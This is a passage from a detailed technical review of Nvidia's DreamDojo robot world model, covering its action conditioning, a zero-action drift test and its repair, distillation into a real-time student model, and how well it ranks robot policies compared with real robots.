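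They first replaced absolute joint positions with relative ones. At every fourth time step, the software sets the robot's current pose as the new zero and expresses the next actions as changes from it. If an elbow bends from 70 to 76 degrees, the input is a change of 6 degrees, the same as for a bend from 20 to 26. Similar movements therefore produce similar inputs wherever they start, so the network has fewer distinct cases to learn.

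The team then divided the 12 actions for each clip into three groups of four, because each compressed frame stands for four ordinary ones. Each group is supplied only to the matching part of the clip. If every part received all 12 actions, a command to close the fingers at the end would also be an input for the opening frames, which it can't have affected, and the network would have to work out which action belongs to which moment.

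DreamDojo instead receives each group of four actions only at the compressed frame it belongs to. A small network turns each group into a vector, which adjusts the main network's internal signals for that frame. The model still passes information between all frames of a clip, so the grouping makes the right timing easier to learn but doesn't enforce it.

The change to the training loss is the extra term with a weight of 0.1, called the temporal consistency loss:

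L_temporal = E[ Σ ‖(z(i+1) − z(i)) − (v(i+1) − v(i))‖² ], summed over i = 1 to K − 1

Here z(i) is the network's output for compressed frame i, v(i) is the correct output, K is the number of compressed frames, and E is the average over training examples. The formula takes the change in the output from one frame to the next, subtracts the correct change, squares the difference and adds up the results.

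If the error in frame i is e(i) = z(i) − v(i), each term equals ‖e(i+1) − e(i)‖², so the loss puts extra weight on motion. An error that stays the same throughout the clip, such as a table drawn slightly too dark, adds nothing to these terms. If the predicted arm lags further and further behind the real one, the error changes at every frame and the terms grow.

To measure what each change contributes, the team trained Cosmos-Predict2.5 on GR-1 recordings alone for 30,000 steps and added the changes one at a time. They tested the resulting models on Counterfactual Eval and on expert demonstrations held out from training. The table gives PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS.

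| Version | Counterfactual Eval | Expert demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| None of the changes | 19.448 / 0.768 / 0.211 | 16.199 / 0.557 / 0.315 |
| Relative actions | 19.482 / 0.772 / 0.212 | 16.522 / 0.576 / 0.304 |
| Relative actions in groups of four | 20.783 / 0.790 / 0.193 | 17.626 / 0.620 / 0.267 |
| The same with the temporal consistency loss | 20.980 / 0.796 / 0.189 | 17.630 / 0.622 / 0.266 |

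Grouping the actions raised PSNR by 1.30 dB on the unusual movements in Counterfactual Eval, which cuts squared error by about a quarter and accounts for 85 percent of the total gain. Gao and colleagues write that relative actions also help significantly, but these added just 0.03 dB on Counterfactual Eval, compared with 0.32 dB on expert demonstrations. The temporal consistency loss added 0.20 dB on Counterfactual Eval and practically nothing on expert demonstrations. The team added these changes in only one order, so relative actions might contribute more if added after the grouping.

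The table also casts doubt on how much human video helps with unusual movements. The last version listed was trained without human video, yet it scored 20.980 dB on Counterfactual Eval, above the finished 2B model's 20.907. The baseline, which also had no human video and had 5,000 fewer steps of robot training, scored 20.472 dB. Gao and colleagues do not explain the gap between these two models, and the runs may have differed in other ways. But since two models without human video differ by 0.51 dB, the 2B model's 0.44 dB gain over the baseline is weak evidence that human video helps. The way the actions enter the network has a larger and clearer effect.

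### What happens when every action is zero

A simple way to test whether the predicted robot follows commands is to command no movement. DreamDojo's actions are relative, so a list of zeros is a command to hold the current pose, and the correct video is a still picture. Researchers at Aether AI and the University of California, San Diego, ran this test in July 2026 for *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models*. They used the DreamDojo versions that Nvidia's team had post-trained on the AgiBot robot. The predicted robot kept moving, with an error of 10.71 pixels for the 2B model and 9.36 for the 14B model.

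The error measure is called FDCE, for foreground displacement Chamfer error. One program marks the robot and the objects it handles, and another follows up to 16 points on them through the video. For each point, the researchers calculate its displacement, meaning how far and in which direction it has moved since the first frame. They then compare the displacements in the predicted video, â(i), with those in the real one, a(j), at each time step:

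d = ½ · mean over i of [min over j of ‖â(i) − a(j)‖] + ½ · mean over j of [min over i of ‖â(i) − a(j)‖]

The first half matches every predicted displacement with the most similar real one and averages the differences. The second half does the same starting from the real displacements, so a movement missing from the prediction also counts as an error. FDCE is the average of d over the video. If the whole gripper should move 40 pixels right but moves only 30, the error is 10 pixels.

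In the zero-action test, all the correct displacements are zero, so the formula gives at most the average distance the points moved. The points on the 2B model's robot therefore drifted by at least 10.71 pixels on average. FDCE compares displacements without checking which point they belong to, so the wrong object moving the right distance could go unnoticed. The tracking is also unreliable when something hides the hand or the motion is fast.

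Across individual rollouts, the correlation between PSNR and motion error was −0.38, so PSNR explained only 14 percent of the variance in motion error. Much of the rest could be noise in the tracking, but a high PSNR does not guarantee that the arm went where it should. This weakens any conclusion about action following drawn from Counterfactual Eval, because all its scores compare images.

### Where the researchers found the cause

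The CD-LAM paper traces the fault to the latent actions. The network that produces them learned only to reconstruct the next frame, so the 32 numbers can also encode camera movement and background changes. A robot's joint commands contain no such information, so post-training has to connect those commands to a model that learned to expect different information in its action input.

They examined the network in three ways:

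- They gave it the same frame twice. With no motion to encode, the vector should be close to zero, but its length was 53 percent of a typical action's.
- They shifted a frame by 3 pixels to imitate a slight camera movement. This also produced a vector more than half as long as a typical action.
- They compared latent actions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Different actions from the same recording averaged 0.283, while examples of the same kind of action from different recordings averaged only 0.132. Sharing a room made two vectors more alike than sharing an action.

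These results are convincing evidence that the latent actions contain much besides action. They don't by themselves prove that the extra information makes the AgiBot robot drift, because the robot version of DreamDojo takes joint commands and no longer uses the network that produces latent actions. To test the connection, the researchers repaired the latent actions and retrained the world model.

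### The repair and its results

The repair adds three terms to the latent-action network's training. The first weights errors on the robot, hands and handled objects 50 times as heavily as errors in the background. The second uses labels that sort clips into 12 broad actions, such as pouring or opening. It pulls the vectors for the same action together and pushes those for different actions apart. Only 37 percent of the frame pairs had a usable label. The third penalises long vectors for pairs of identical frames and limits how much information the vectors can carry.

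The team trained the latent-action network this way for 1,000 updates on 100 hours of DreamDojo's human video, then trained the world model for 2,000 updates on the new latent actions. Finally, they adapted the world model to about 300 hours of AgiBot recordings. They trained a small network to translate the robot's 22 command numbers into a latent action, whereas Nvidia's team had reset the first layer of the action input.

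After the repair, identical frames produced a vector 4 percent as long as a typical action's, and the similarity gap between shared room and shared action shrank from 0.151 to 0.014. The table shows the effect on 300 AgiBot clips held out from training, with errors given as FDCE in pixels. For the last column, the researchers took the actions from a different video and checked whether the predicted robot reproduced that video's motion.

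| Model | Mean error | Median error | PSNR | Error with zero actions | Error with another video's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | 12.63 | 8.15 | 19.85 | 10.71 | 24.36 |
| CD-LAM 2B | 8.24 | 6.75 | 20.60 | 5.03 | 22.55 |
| DreamDojo 14B | 11.11 | 8.98 | 20.01 | 9.36 | 24.82 |
| CD-LAM 14B | 7.73 | 5.99 | 21.01 | 2.18 | 21.11 |

The mean error fell by 35 percent for the 2B model and 30 percent for the 14B model. The 2B model's median fell by only 17 percent, which means much of its improvement came from having fewer very bad rollouts. The largest change was in the zero-action test, where the 14B model's unwanted motion dropped by more than three quarters. When the actions came from another video, the improvement was 7 percent for the 2B model and 15 percent for the 14B model. Some error is unavoidable in that test, because the same joint movement covers a different distance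 on screen when it starts from a different pose, but following unfamiliar commands is clearly still difficult.

DreamDojo's original 14B model produces better pictures than the 2B model, but the robot arm it predicts is unlikely to follow commands much more closely. Its mean error is slightly lower than the 2B model's, and its median error is higher.

The AgiBot comparison can't show which part of the repair helped, because the repaired models also had extra training on human video and a different way of feeding in commands. They had far less robot training, with 3,000 updates for the 2B model and 6,000 for the 14B model, against 50,000 for Nvidia's versions. The CD-LAM team made a cleaner comparison before robot training, after training the original and repaired versions on the same human video for the same number of updates. On 300 EgoDex clips, the repair cut the error from 34.00 to 19.63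 pixels for the 2B model and from 40.29 to 29.87 pixels for the 14B model. This supports the claim that better latent actions lead to better action following.

However, one of the team's experiments complicates this explanation. They removed each new training term in turn and measured the error on robot actions. The error rose from 17.23 to 18.40 pixels without the extra weight on the robot and objects, and to 19.07 without the sorting by action. But it fell to 16.10 without the term that corrects the response to identical frames, even though the network's response to small camera shifts became about five times as strong. So the most striking faults in the audit may not be the ones that do the most harm when the robot moves. The identical-frames term could still help keep the robot still, but the team did not report the zero-action test for this experiment.

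DreamDojo users need little data to make the repair. With one hour of human video for the latent-action stage, the 2B model's mean error fell to 8.91 pixels, and with 1,000 hours it fell to 7.97. The researchers have released their code and models, and report gains from using the repaired latent actions to train policies.

### How DreamDojo compares with other models

On AgiBot recordings, DreamDojo follows commands less closely than several competitors. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, compared it with their own model and three others on 800 recorded episodes and 160 altered action sequences. They made each altered sequence by shifting the gripper's final position and computing a new path to it. They then scored how closely the gripper's path in the predicted video matched the commanded path, allowing for differences in timing. A higher score means a closer match.

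| Model | Recorded actions | Altered actions |
|---|---|---|
| DreamTrue | 0.8772 | 0.8831 |
| Genie Envisioner | 0.8124 | 0.7379 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.8063 | 0.7817 |
| EnerVerse-AC | 0.8058 | 0.6828 |
| DreamDojo | 0.6578 | 0.6407 |

DreamDojo comes last in both columns, although its overall video quality score of 70.01 is within the others' range of 68.61 to 72.51. It follows even the recorded actions poorly, and its score for following actions barely drops when the actions change, so unusual commands are not its main difficulty in this test.

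The ranking does not necessarily contradict the simulator test by Chen and colleagues, in which DreamDojo did best of six models, because DreamDojo is the only model in both tests and the conditions differed. Chen and colleagues trained all their models on the same simulated robot data, while Li and colleagues gave each model its commands in the form it was designed for. DreamTrue receives a camera-view rendering of the robot carrying out the planned movement, and GE-Sim 2.0 receives a similar visual guide, but DreamDojo receives only joint commands.

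Further training can improve how well DreamDojo follows actions, depending on what the training rewards. *ACWM-RM* (Hong, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several videos for the same input and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The network that scored the videos was trained to tell a real video's true actions from altered ones and to pick the generated video with the better picture.

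On ten AgiBot tasks not used in this training, DreamDojo 2B's score for matching the real gripper path rose from 14.84 to 16.41. Higher is again better, but the scale differs from that of Li and colleagues' scores. When Hong and colleagues instead rewarded the model for PSNR and LPIPS, its PSNR rose from 23.13 to 24.20 dB, but its path score fell from 14.84 to 14.05. Because the pictures can improve while the motion gets worse, a developer can't rely on PSNR to choose a model for testing policies.

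### Movements that Nvidia's team found difficult

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that DreamDojo is still poor at uncommon actions such as slapping and fast waving, though they give no measurements. The frame rate may be part of the reason. At roughly 10 frames a second, a hand waving back and forth three times a second appears in only about three frames per wave, and one group of four actions covers more than a whole wave. Gao and colleagues propose training on a wider range of actions, for example by adding recordings of policies controlling robots. Chen and colleagues included such recordings in the broader data that cut DreamDojo's error by a quarter, but they tested in simulation and did not measure fast movements separately.

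## Running in real time under a human operator

People who control a robot remotely watch its hands and correct them as they go. To steer a robot in predicted video the same way, they need a model that generates the video at least as fast as the real robot would move and responds soon after each command. DreamDojo's full model is too slow for this. Gao and colleagues therefore distilled it into a faster student model, measured how much accuracy it lost, and used it to steer a virtual Unitree G1.

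### Why the full model is too slow

The full model runs its whole network once for each of its 35 denoising steps. It generates 2.72 frames a second, so a block of 12 frames, which covers 1.2 seconds of robot time, takes 4.4 seconds.

The operator would also have to choose all 12 actions in a block before seeing the effect of any of them. The model uses bidirectional attention, which lets each frame in a block draw on information from every other frame, including later ones. It therefore needs all 12 actions before it can start on the block, and the first frame isn't ready until the last one is.

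### How Self Forcing trains a faster copy

The team built on Self Forcing, a published method for turning a slow video generator into one that streams. The student starts with the teacher's weights but differs from it in two ways. First, it uses causal attention, so a compressed frame can draw on earlier frames but not later ones. Since each compressed frame stands for four ordinary frames, the student can deliver its video four frames at a time, using the previous 12 as context. Second, it removes the noise in 4 steps instead of the teacher's 35.

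The copied weights suit neither change, because they come from a network that took many small steps and could look ahead. The team therefore began with a warm-up. They had the teacher generate 10,000 clips and saved the path from noise to finished video each time. The student receives a partly noisy clip x(t) from one of these paths and has to predict the finished clip x(0) in one go:

L_warmup = E ‖G_student(x(t), t) − x(0)‖²

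G_student is the student's output, and E is the average over training examples. During the warm-up, the earlier frames the student uses all come from the teacher. In use, it will have only its own frames, which contain small errors. A student that wasn't trained on such errors may add to them with every block.

In the next stage, the student therefore continues from frames it has generated itself. Its videos now go their own way, so there is no finished clip to compare them with. The team instead trained the student to produce videos that the teacher could plausibly have produced. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Nobody can calculate it directly for video, but it is possible to estimate its gradient, the direction in which to adjust the student's weights θ:

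∇L_distill = −E[ (s_real(x(t), t) − s_fake(x(t), t)) · dG_student/dθ ]

Here x(t) is one of the student's own videos with noise added. The two s terms, called scores, each give the direction in which to change a video to make it more probable. The score s_real comes from the teacher and points towards videos typical of the teacher. The score s_fake comes from a third network, trained on the student's output, and points towards videos typical of the student. Training changes the student's output only where the two scores differ. For example, if the student often draws cups with smeared rims and the teacher doesn't, the scores differ at the rims, and training pushes the student towards sharper ones.

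KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Gao and colleagues write it as D_KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student), but their gradient averages over the student's videos, which makes it the gradient of D_KL(p_student ‖ p_teacher). That version heavily penalises the student for producing videos the teacher almost never would, but much less for leaving out something the teacher would sometimes show. If a nudged cup falls over in half of the teacher's predictions, the student could learn to predict that it stays standing nearly every time. Gao and colleagues did not test whether the student's predictions vary less than the teacher's.

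DreamDojo changes Self Forcing in one respect, to make long videos more stable. The student generates a random number of frames between 13 and 49, and the loss applies only to the last 13, the length of clip the teacher works with. This trains the student to continue from several seconds of its own errors. But even the longest training video lasts under five seconds, and the loss never compares frame 49 with frame 1. If a towel slowly changed colour over half a minute, every stretch of 13 frames could still look fine.

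Distillation is cheap compared with pretraining. It took 10,000 updates for the warm-up and 3,000 for the second stage, on 64 H100s.

Gao and colleagues did not test the student without one of the stages, but Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did so with a very similar procedure. Their paper, *RynnWorld-Teleop*, presents a world model from Alibaba's DAMO Academy that an operator steers with hand movements. On 50 five-second videos of human hands, their finished student scored 22.25 dB in PSNR, compared with 19.25 dB for a version without distribution matching and 14.26 dB for one without the warm-up. The team may also have fine-tuned the teacher differently for those two versions, but a gap of 8 dB is hard to explain that way, so the warm-up appears to be essential.

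### The one-minute test

To test the student on long videos, the team ran it and its teacher on the GR-1 Long Eval test set. Each model generated 600 frames, or one minute, of tasks with several stages. Both are 2B models and ran on one H100. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the measured speeds.

| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR (higher is better) | 14.086 | 13.146 |
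| SSIM (higher is better) | 0.442 | 0.379 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.412 | 0.485 |
| Frames a second | 2.72 | 10.81 |
| Frames generated at a time | 12 | 4 |
| Earlier frames the model can use | 1 | 12 |
| Time to generate one minute | 221 s | 56 s |
| Wait for each block | 4.4 s | 0.4 s |

The student takes about a ninth as many denoising steps per frame as the teacher but is only four times as fast. This is probably because some of the work, such as decoding compressed frames into pixels, doesn't shrink with the number of steps. Decoding takes 23 percent of the time in RynnWorld-Teleop's student, which also uses 4 steps.

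At roughly 10 frames per second of robot time, the student runs 8 percent faster than real time requires, which leaves little room for a slower chip or a second task on the same chip. The wait for each block falls by a factor of 12 because the student is faster and its blocks are a third as long.

An operator's delay is somewhat longer than that wait, because the student needs all four actions for a block. At 10 actions a second, the fourth arrives 0.3 seconds after the first. Adding 0.37 seconds of computing gives nearly 0.7 seconds between a movement and its appearance on screen, not counting any delay in the controller or display. I estimated this from the published speeds, as Gao and colleagues do not report the delay itself. An operator would notice it and would probably have to slow down for precise work such as closing the fingers on a small object.

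### What a minute "without degradation" means

The student's PSNR is 0.94 dB below the teacher's, which means 24 percent more squared error, and its SSIM and LPIPS are clearly worse too. Gao and colleagues call this "minor degradation" beside the results, which is more accurate than the claim in their introduction that people can interact with the student for more than a minute "without degradation". They may have meant that the picture doesn't deteriorate as the minute goes on, but they give only averages over the whole minute, so readers can't check whether the last ten seconds are worse than the first.

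The teacher's scores are also low. Its 14.1 dB means that a typical pixel's brightness is off by about 50 steps out of 255, compared with about 56 steps at the student's 13.1 dB. The 2B model scored between 18.8 and 21.1 dB in the five-second tests with unfamiliar objects.

However, the pictures can still look realistic and physically plausible when scores are low after a minute. PSNR compares each predicted frame with the real frame from the same moment. Suppose the robot's arm covers 10 percent of the picture and differs from the table behind it by 100 brightness levels. If the model draws the arm perfectly but in a place that doesn't overlap its true position, the pixels are wrong both where the arm should be and where the model drew it, which is 20 percent of the picture. The mean squared error is 0.2 × 100² = 2,000, and the PSNR is 15.1 dB. If the model left the arm out, only 10 percent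 of the pixels would be wrong, and the PSNR would rise to 18.1 dB.

Small differences between a rollout and the recording can grow over a minute. If the predicted hand pushes a cup 3 cm too far, the cup stays out of place for the rest of the video, and the next grasp may miss it. The rollout can therefore diverge from the recording while each frame still looks realistic. This hardly matters to an operator who is improvising, but it would be a serious fault in policy evaluation if it changed whether the task succeeded.

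*DreamFAR* (2026), a paper on a world model from Amazon's robotics group FAR and three universities, gives some idea of what such scores look like. The researchers tested four models on 1,000 one-minute recordings from the two-armed YAM robot. DreamFAR averaged 16.4 dB, and Cosmos-Predict2.5, the model DreamDojo is based on, averaged 15.8 dB. WEAVER, another model, averaged 14.5 dB. In the sample the researchers describe, its main view stayed roughly coherent while its wrist-camera views filled with invented texture. The lowest-scoring model, at 11.0 dB, collapsed into a blur within ten seconds. DreamDojo's teacher and student score between these last two, but the comparison is loose because the robots and cameras differ and the DreamFAR team gave each model 15 seconds of real video to start from.

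The DreamFAR team also used FID (Fréchet inception distance), which helps to separate drift from decay. It compares the general look of a large set of predicted frames with that of a large set of real ones, without pairing them up, so an arm that arrives a second late has little effect on the score. Lower is better. Over the minute, DreamFAR's FID rose from 15 to 32 and Cosmos-Predict2.5's from 30 to 73, so the pictures themselves got worse, especially in the second model. Gao and colleagues published no FID score for DreamDojo.

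### What the student remembers

The student is better than its teacher at keeping track of hidden objects. The teacher starts each block from a single frame, so if the robot's arm is covering a cup in that frame, the teacher has no information that the cup exists. The student can use the last 12 frames. In samples from Gao and colleagues, an object disappears behind something and the student brings it back correctly, while the teacher fails to. They also found the student more robust when the camera moves. These are selected examples, though, and the team did not count how often the student succeeds.

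Twelve frames cover only 1.2 seconds, and many objects in household tasks are out of sight for longer. DreamFAR tested a similar case on a task where a robot sorts condiment bottles into a bin, using a version of the model with one second of recent video and without longer-term memory. When the wrist camera turned away from the bin and back, the model showed the bin as empty.

They addressed this by saving a frame whenever the model predicts that a gripper has touched or released an object, and retrieving it when the gripper returns to a similar position. With two such saved frames, the bin had the right contents, and PSNR in the wrist views rose from 18.66 to 19.25 dB. When frames were saved once a second instead, PSNR was 18.99 dB and the bottles were wrong. DreamDojo's student has no similar mechanism, so it would probably get the bottles wrong too.

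### How much of the benefit from human video survives

The tests with unfamiliar objects showed that a student model still benefits if its teacher learned from human video. The table gives the full scores in the order PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS.

| Test set | Student without human video | Student with human video |
|---|---|---|
| In-lab Eval | 20.304 / 0.770 / 0.230 | 20.733 / 0.782 / 0.220 |
| EgoDex Eval | 19.119 / 0.762 / 0.240 | 19.313 / 0.765 / 0.235 |
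| DreamDojo-HV Eval | 17.869 / 0.736 / 0.259 | 18.195 / 0.740 / 0.254 |
| Counterfactual Eval | 19.782 / 0.758 / 0.232 | 19.891 / 0.746 / 0.234 |

On the first three sets, human video improves the student's SSIM and LPIPS, which it did not do for the full 2B model. The gain in PSNR is smaller than before distillation. The full 2B model's lead over Cosmos-Predict2.5 was 0.54 dB on In-lab Eval, and about 80 percent of that remains after distillation. The share is 60 percent on DreamDojo-HV Eval, 42 percent on EgoDex Eval, and a quarter on the unusual movements of Counterfactual Eval. Gao and colleagues still write that the student with human video is significantly better on all four sets.

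The choice of distillation data may explain part of the loss. The team distilled the model on the same GR-1 recordings they had used for post-training, so the student was not trained on the objects and movements that appear only in the human videos. It can retain what the teacher learned about them only through the weights copied from the teacher. If this explanation is right, a developer could improve the student by having the teacher generate additional training clips from starting images with more varied objects. Nobody has published that experiment for DreamDojo.

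### Steering a virtual G1

For the live demonstration, Gao and colleagues ran the 2B model on a desktop computer with one RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card. A PICO virtual-reality controller captured the operator's movements, and software passed them to the model as commands for the upper body of a G1. The operator watched the predicted video and steered the simulated robot in it, without using a physical robot.

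The team reports that live control of the G1 on the RTX 5090 ran at real-time speed and shows it in videos on the project page, but published no measurements of it. The team measured 10.81 frames a second with the GR-1 student on an H100 and gives no frame rate for the G1 on the RTX 5090. It also doesn't report the delay, how many people tried it, which tasks they attempted or how often they succeeded. None of the image scores cover the G1.

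Watching such a video is also a poor way to judge how well the model follows commands, because the operator corrects the model's errors much as they would their own. If the predicted hand stops 2 cm short of a cup, the operator sees the gap and reaches further, and the grasp looks successful. On a real robot, the same commands might have knocked the cup over. This becomes a problem when someone wants to reuse the commands, for instance as training data for a policy.

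A proper test would measure how the robot responds to specific commands. In *NVIDIA Cosmos-H-Dreams*, an article on a real-time world model for surgical robots, NVIDIA (2026) lists measurements it considers necessary beyond picture quality. They include whether the tool tip reaches the commanded position, whether the gripper opens and closes on command, and whether the robot stays still when the operator does. DreamDojo is known to be weak on the last of these, because the full model's AgiBot robot kept moving in the zero-action test. It is unknown whether the distilled G1 model also drifts, but if it does, an operator would see the robot move during pauses.

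Speed also matters when software controls the robot. The team used a distilled 2B model to compare possible actions for a real AgiBot robot before it moved.

### Faster models released later in 2026

DreamDojo was among the faster robot world models when it appeared, but several models released since then run much faster.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Robot | Frames a second | Hardware (one chip or card) |
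|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo student | February | Fourier GR-1 | 10.81 | H100 |
| Interactive World Simulator | March | ALOHA, a pair of arms | 15 | RTX 4090 |
| RynnWorld-Teleop | July | Tianji M6 with two dexterous hands | 40 | H100 |
| Cosmos-H-Dreams | July | da Vinci Research Kit, for surgery | about 160 | RTX PRO 6000 |
| DreamFAR | November | YAM, a pair of arms | 10 | Commercial GPU, model not named |

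The Cosmos-H-Dreams result is the most informative about DreamDojo. Cosmos-H-Dreams starts from the 2B version of Cosmos-Predict2.5 and uses the same kind of distillation, with a causal warm-up followed by Self Forcing. It needs as few as two denoising steps and runs on *FlashDreams*, NVIDIA's software library for speeding up streaming video models. NVIDIA found that the library made a text-to-video model built with Self Forcing run 2.12 times as fast. The same gain would take DreamDojo's student to about 23 frames a second with no further training, though the library does not list DreamDojo as a supported model. Gao and colleagues also expected better engineering to make DreamDojo considerably faster.

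NVIDIA also gives instructions for fine-tuning and distilling Cosmos-H-Dreams on other data, which may help groups that have to distill DreamDojo themselves. NVIDIA lengthened the surgical teacher's clips in stages from 12 frames to 72 before distilling it. This step differs from DreamDojo's procedure and is worth copying because the student's training signal can then cover inconsistencies that develop over several seconds.

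RynnWorld-Teleop runs on the same type of chip as DreamDojo's student and generates larger frames, 480 × 832 pixels, from a base model with 5 billion parameters. It gained more speed from distillation than DreamDojo did, but lost more quality. Distillation made it 14 times as fast as its teacher and cut its PSNR on robot videos by 3.9 dB, from 22.53 to 18.66 dB, in five-second clips. DreamDojo's student is four times as fast as its teacher and scores 0.4 to 1.1 dB below the full 2B model in clips of the same length.

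How responsive a model feels depends on its delay as well as its frame rate. DreamFAR works on 16 frames at once, each at a different stage of denoising, and finishes one at every step. It generates a steady 10 frames a second, but a command takes 16 steps, or 1.6 seconds, to show up on screen. By the estimate above, DreamDojo's student responds in less than half that time at nearly the same frame rate.

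A fast model that is stable on a few tasks may also fail on a wider range. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* reports stable video for more than 10 minutes on a gaming graphics card, in tests with six real-world tasks and one simulated one. The DreamFAR team trained a version of the same model on recordings of 201 tasks, and in their comparison its video collapsed into a blur.

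## Scoring robot policies without the robot

Training a robot policy produces a series of checkpoints, and the last one is not always the best. If a world model could rank them reliably, researchers would need to test only the best two or three on the robot.

Gao and colleagues tried this with DreamDojo on one task, packing fruit into a bag, and found a correlation of 0.995 with the real robot's success rates. In November 2026, an outside group tested DreamDojo on three other robots and found correlations of 0.33 to 0.47. Both results can be right, because the tests used different policies, tasks, training data and numbers of trials.

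### The fruit-packing test

Gao and colleagues trained a policy on recordings of the AgiBot robot packing fruit. The policy was a variant of Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 that needs only one camera and no joint readings. They then post-trained the 2B DreamDojo world model on the same recordings, so it had already learned from this robot doing this task.

The team took several checkpoints from the policy's training and ran each one on the real robot in 20 scenes. The scenes had different combinations of pears, mangoes, bananas and starfruit, in different places on the table. Each run lasted about 80 seconds and scored 20 percent for each fruit that ended up in the bag, so five fruits scored 100 percent.

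DreamDojo predicted each run from its first image, generating the full 80 seconds of video. People scored these videos by the same criteria as the real runs. Each checkpoint's real and predicted success rates are averages over the 20 scenes.

The policy almost certainly chose its actions from the predicted frames, although Gao and colleagues do not say so explicitly. DreamDojo predicts one camera view and no joint readings, and the team built a policy that needs only that view. They would have had little reason to do so if they had only replayed commands recorded on the robot.

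An 80-second run is about 800 frames, or 67 rounds of prediction. The full model takes nearly five minutes to generate a run on an H100, and a little over an hour and a half to generate 20 scenes. The real robot needs 27 minutes for the same 20 scenes, plus the time to lay out the fruit. A single chip is no faster than the robot, but a developer can run all the scenes at once on 20 chips without resetting a table. Someone still has to watch and score the videos.

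### What the two scores measure

The team reported two scores, a Pearson correlation (r) of 0.995 and a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) of 0.003. If R(i) is the real success rate of checkpoint i, S(i) is its rate in the world model, and R̄ and S̄ are the averages over all checkpoints, then

r = Σ (R(i) − R̄)(S(i) − S̄) / √( Σ (R(i) − R̄)² · Σ (S(i) − S̄)² )

The result is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, around 0 if there is no linear relationship, and −1 if they lie on a falling line.

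MMRV comes from Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, who built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing policies trained on real robots. They saw two weaknesses in r. It penalises a simulator that ranks every policy correctly if the points lie on a curve. It also swings widely when the policies are almost equally good, because small random differences then decide the result. MMRV instead looks at pairs that the simulator puts in the wrong order and weights each mistake by how much it matters on the real robot:

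V(i, j) = |R(i) − R(j)| if the model misorders i and j, and 0 if it doesn't

MMRV = (1/N) · Σ over i of [max over j of V(i, j)]

N is the number of policies or checkpoints. Suppose three checkpoints have real success rates of 10, 30 and 32 percent, and the model reverses the order of the last two. The worst violation is 0 for the first checkpoint and 2 points for each of the others, so MMRV is 4/3 points, or 0.013. If the model instead reverses the first two, their worst violations are 20 points each, and MMRV rises to 0.133. An ordinary rank correlation would treat the two mistakes alike.

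DreamDojo's MMRV of 0.003 is an average of 0.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Each of the 100 fruits a checkpoint could bag counts for one point, so DreamDojo can only have misordered or tied checkpoints that performed almost equally on the robot.

However, neither score measures how accurate the predicted success rates are. Suppose three checkpoints succeed 10, 30 and 50 percent of the time on the real robot and 30, 50 and 70 percent of the time in the world model. The points lie on a straight line and the order is correct, so r is 1 and MMRV is 0, yet every predicted rate is 20 percentage points too high. A developer who only wants the best checkpoint would still choose correctly, but one who needs a policy that works at least 70 percent of the time would approve a checkpoint that fails half the time on the real robot.

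For example, *DREAM* (2026), a project that rebuilds a robot's workspace in a simulator, reports correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks and an MMRV of 0, but in most cases the simulated success rate was 7 to 14 points below the real one. Li, Hsu and colleagues never intended their scores to measure this gap, since they aimed to preserve the relative performance of policies.

The scores are also averages, which hide disagreements about individual runs. If DreamDojo shows the pear in the bag in scene 3 and on the table in scene 7, and the real robot does the opposite, the average is the same. Gao and colleagues did not publish a scene-by-scene comparison. Both runs may also fail for different reasons. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the reference robot drops a cloth, while the robot in the predicted video tries to pick up the basket.

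### Why the predicted success rates were too high

Policies often had higher success rates in DreamDojo than on real robots. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and attribute it to the model's difficulty in generating subtle failures, but they don't say how large the gap was.

A simple model explains how the rates can be too high while r stays close to 1. Suppose the world model shows every real success correctly but turns a fixed share q of failures into successes. A policy with a real success rate p then has a predicted rate of

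S = p + q(1 − p) = q + (1 − q)p

This is a straight line, so r is still 1. If q is 20 percent, real rates of 10, 30 and 50 percent become 28, 44 and 60 percent. The error shrinks from 18 points to 10 as the policy improves, because a better policy has fewer failures to convert into successes, so a developer can't correct the rates by subtracting the same number from each. Running a few checkpoints on the real robot and fitting a line would work better, although the line might not hold for another task.

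Other world models show a similar pattern. Li and colleagues compared predicted and true outcomes for four policies on three simulated two-armed tasks, each in an easy and a hard version. Their baseline model often showed failed grasps as completed ones, mostly where the true success rate was low. Its average error was 12.92 percentage points, compared with 7.08 for their own model, DreamTrue. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports that tasks were easier in both world models tested than on the real robot, though each policy had only five real runs per task.

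Evaluators can also underrate policies. A comparison model in *PrimeSim* (2026) had a correlation of 0.91 but underrated the three strongest of eight policies by 12 to 18 points, and those are the policies a developer would most want to tell apart.

### Lower correlations on three other robots

*Learning What Actions Change* (2026) gives the most direct outside test of DreamDojo as a policy evaluator. Its main subject is AFFECT, an extra training objective that makes a world model respond more accurately to small changes in the actions. To test it, the researchers trained several world models with and without AFFECT and compared the success rates in those models with the rates on real or simulated robots.

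The test used a simulated UR5e arm, a real Franka arm in the DROID dataset's standard set-up, and ALOHA-2, a real pair of arms. DreamDojo started from the 2B version that Nvidia's team had post-trained on the GR-1. All the world models then trained on the same recordings, with the same number of samples. During the test, the policies chose their actions from the predicted frames. The table gives the correlation (r) between predicted and actual success rates.

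| World model | UR5e (simulated) | DROID arm (real) | ALOHA-2 (real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iVideoGPT | 0.334 | 0.151 | 0.155 |
| CoCo | 0.130 | 0.212 | 0.225 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.310 | 0.236 | 0.399 |
| Cosmos 3 | 0.091 | 0.425 | 0.298 |
| Cosmos 3 with AFFECT | 0.334 | 0.583 | 0.694 |
| DreamDojo | 0.451 | 0.468 | 0.325 |
| DreamDojo with AFFECT | 0.686 | 0.790 | 0.490 |

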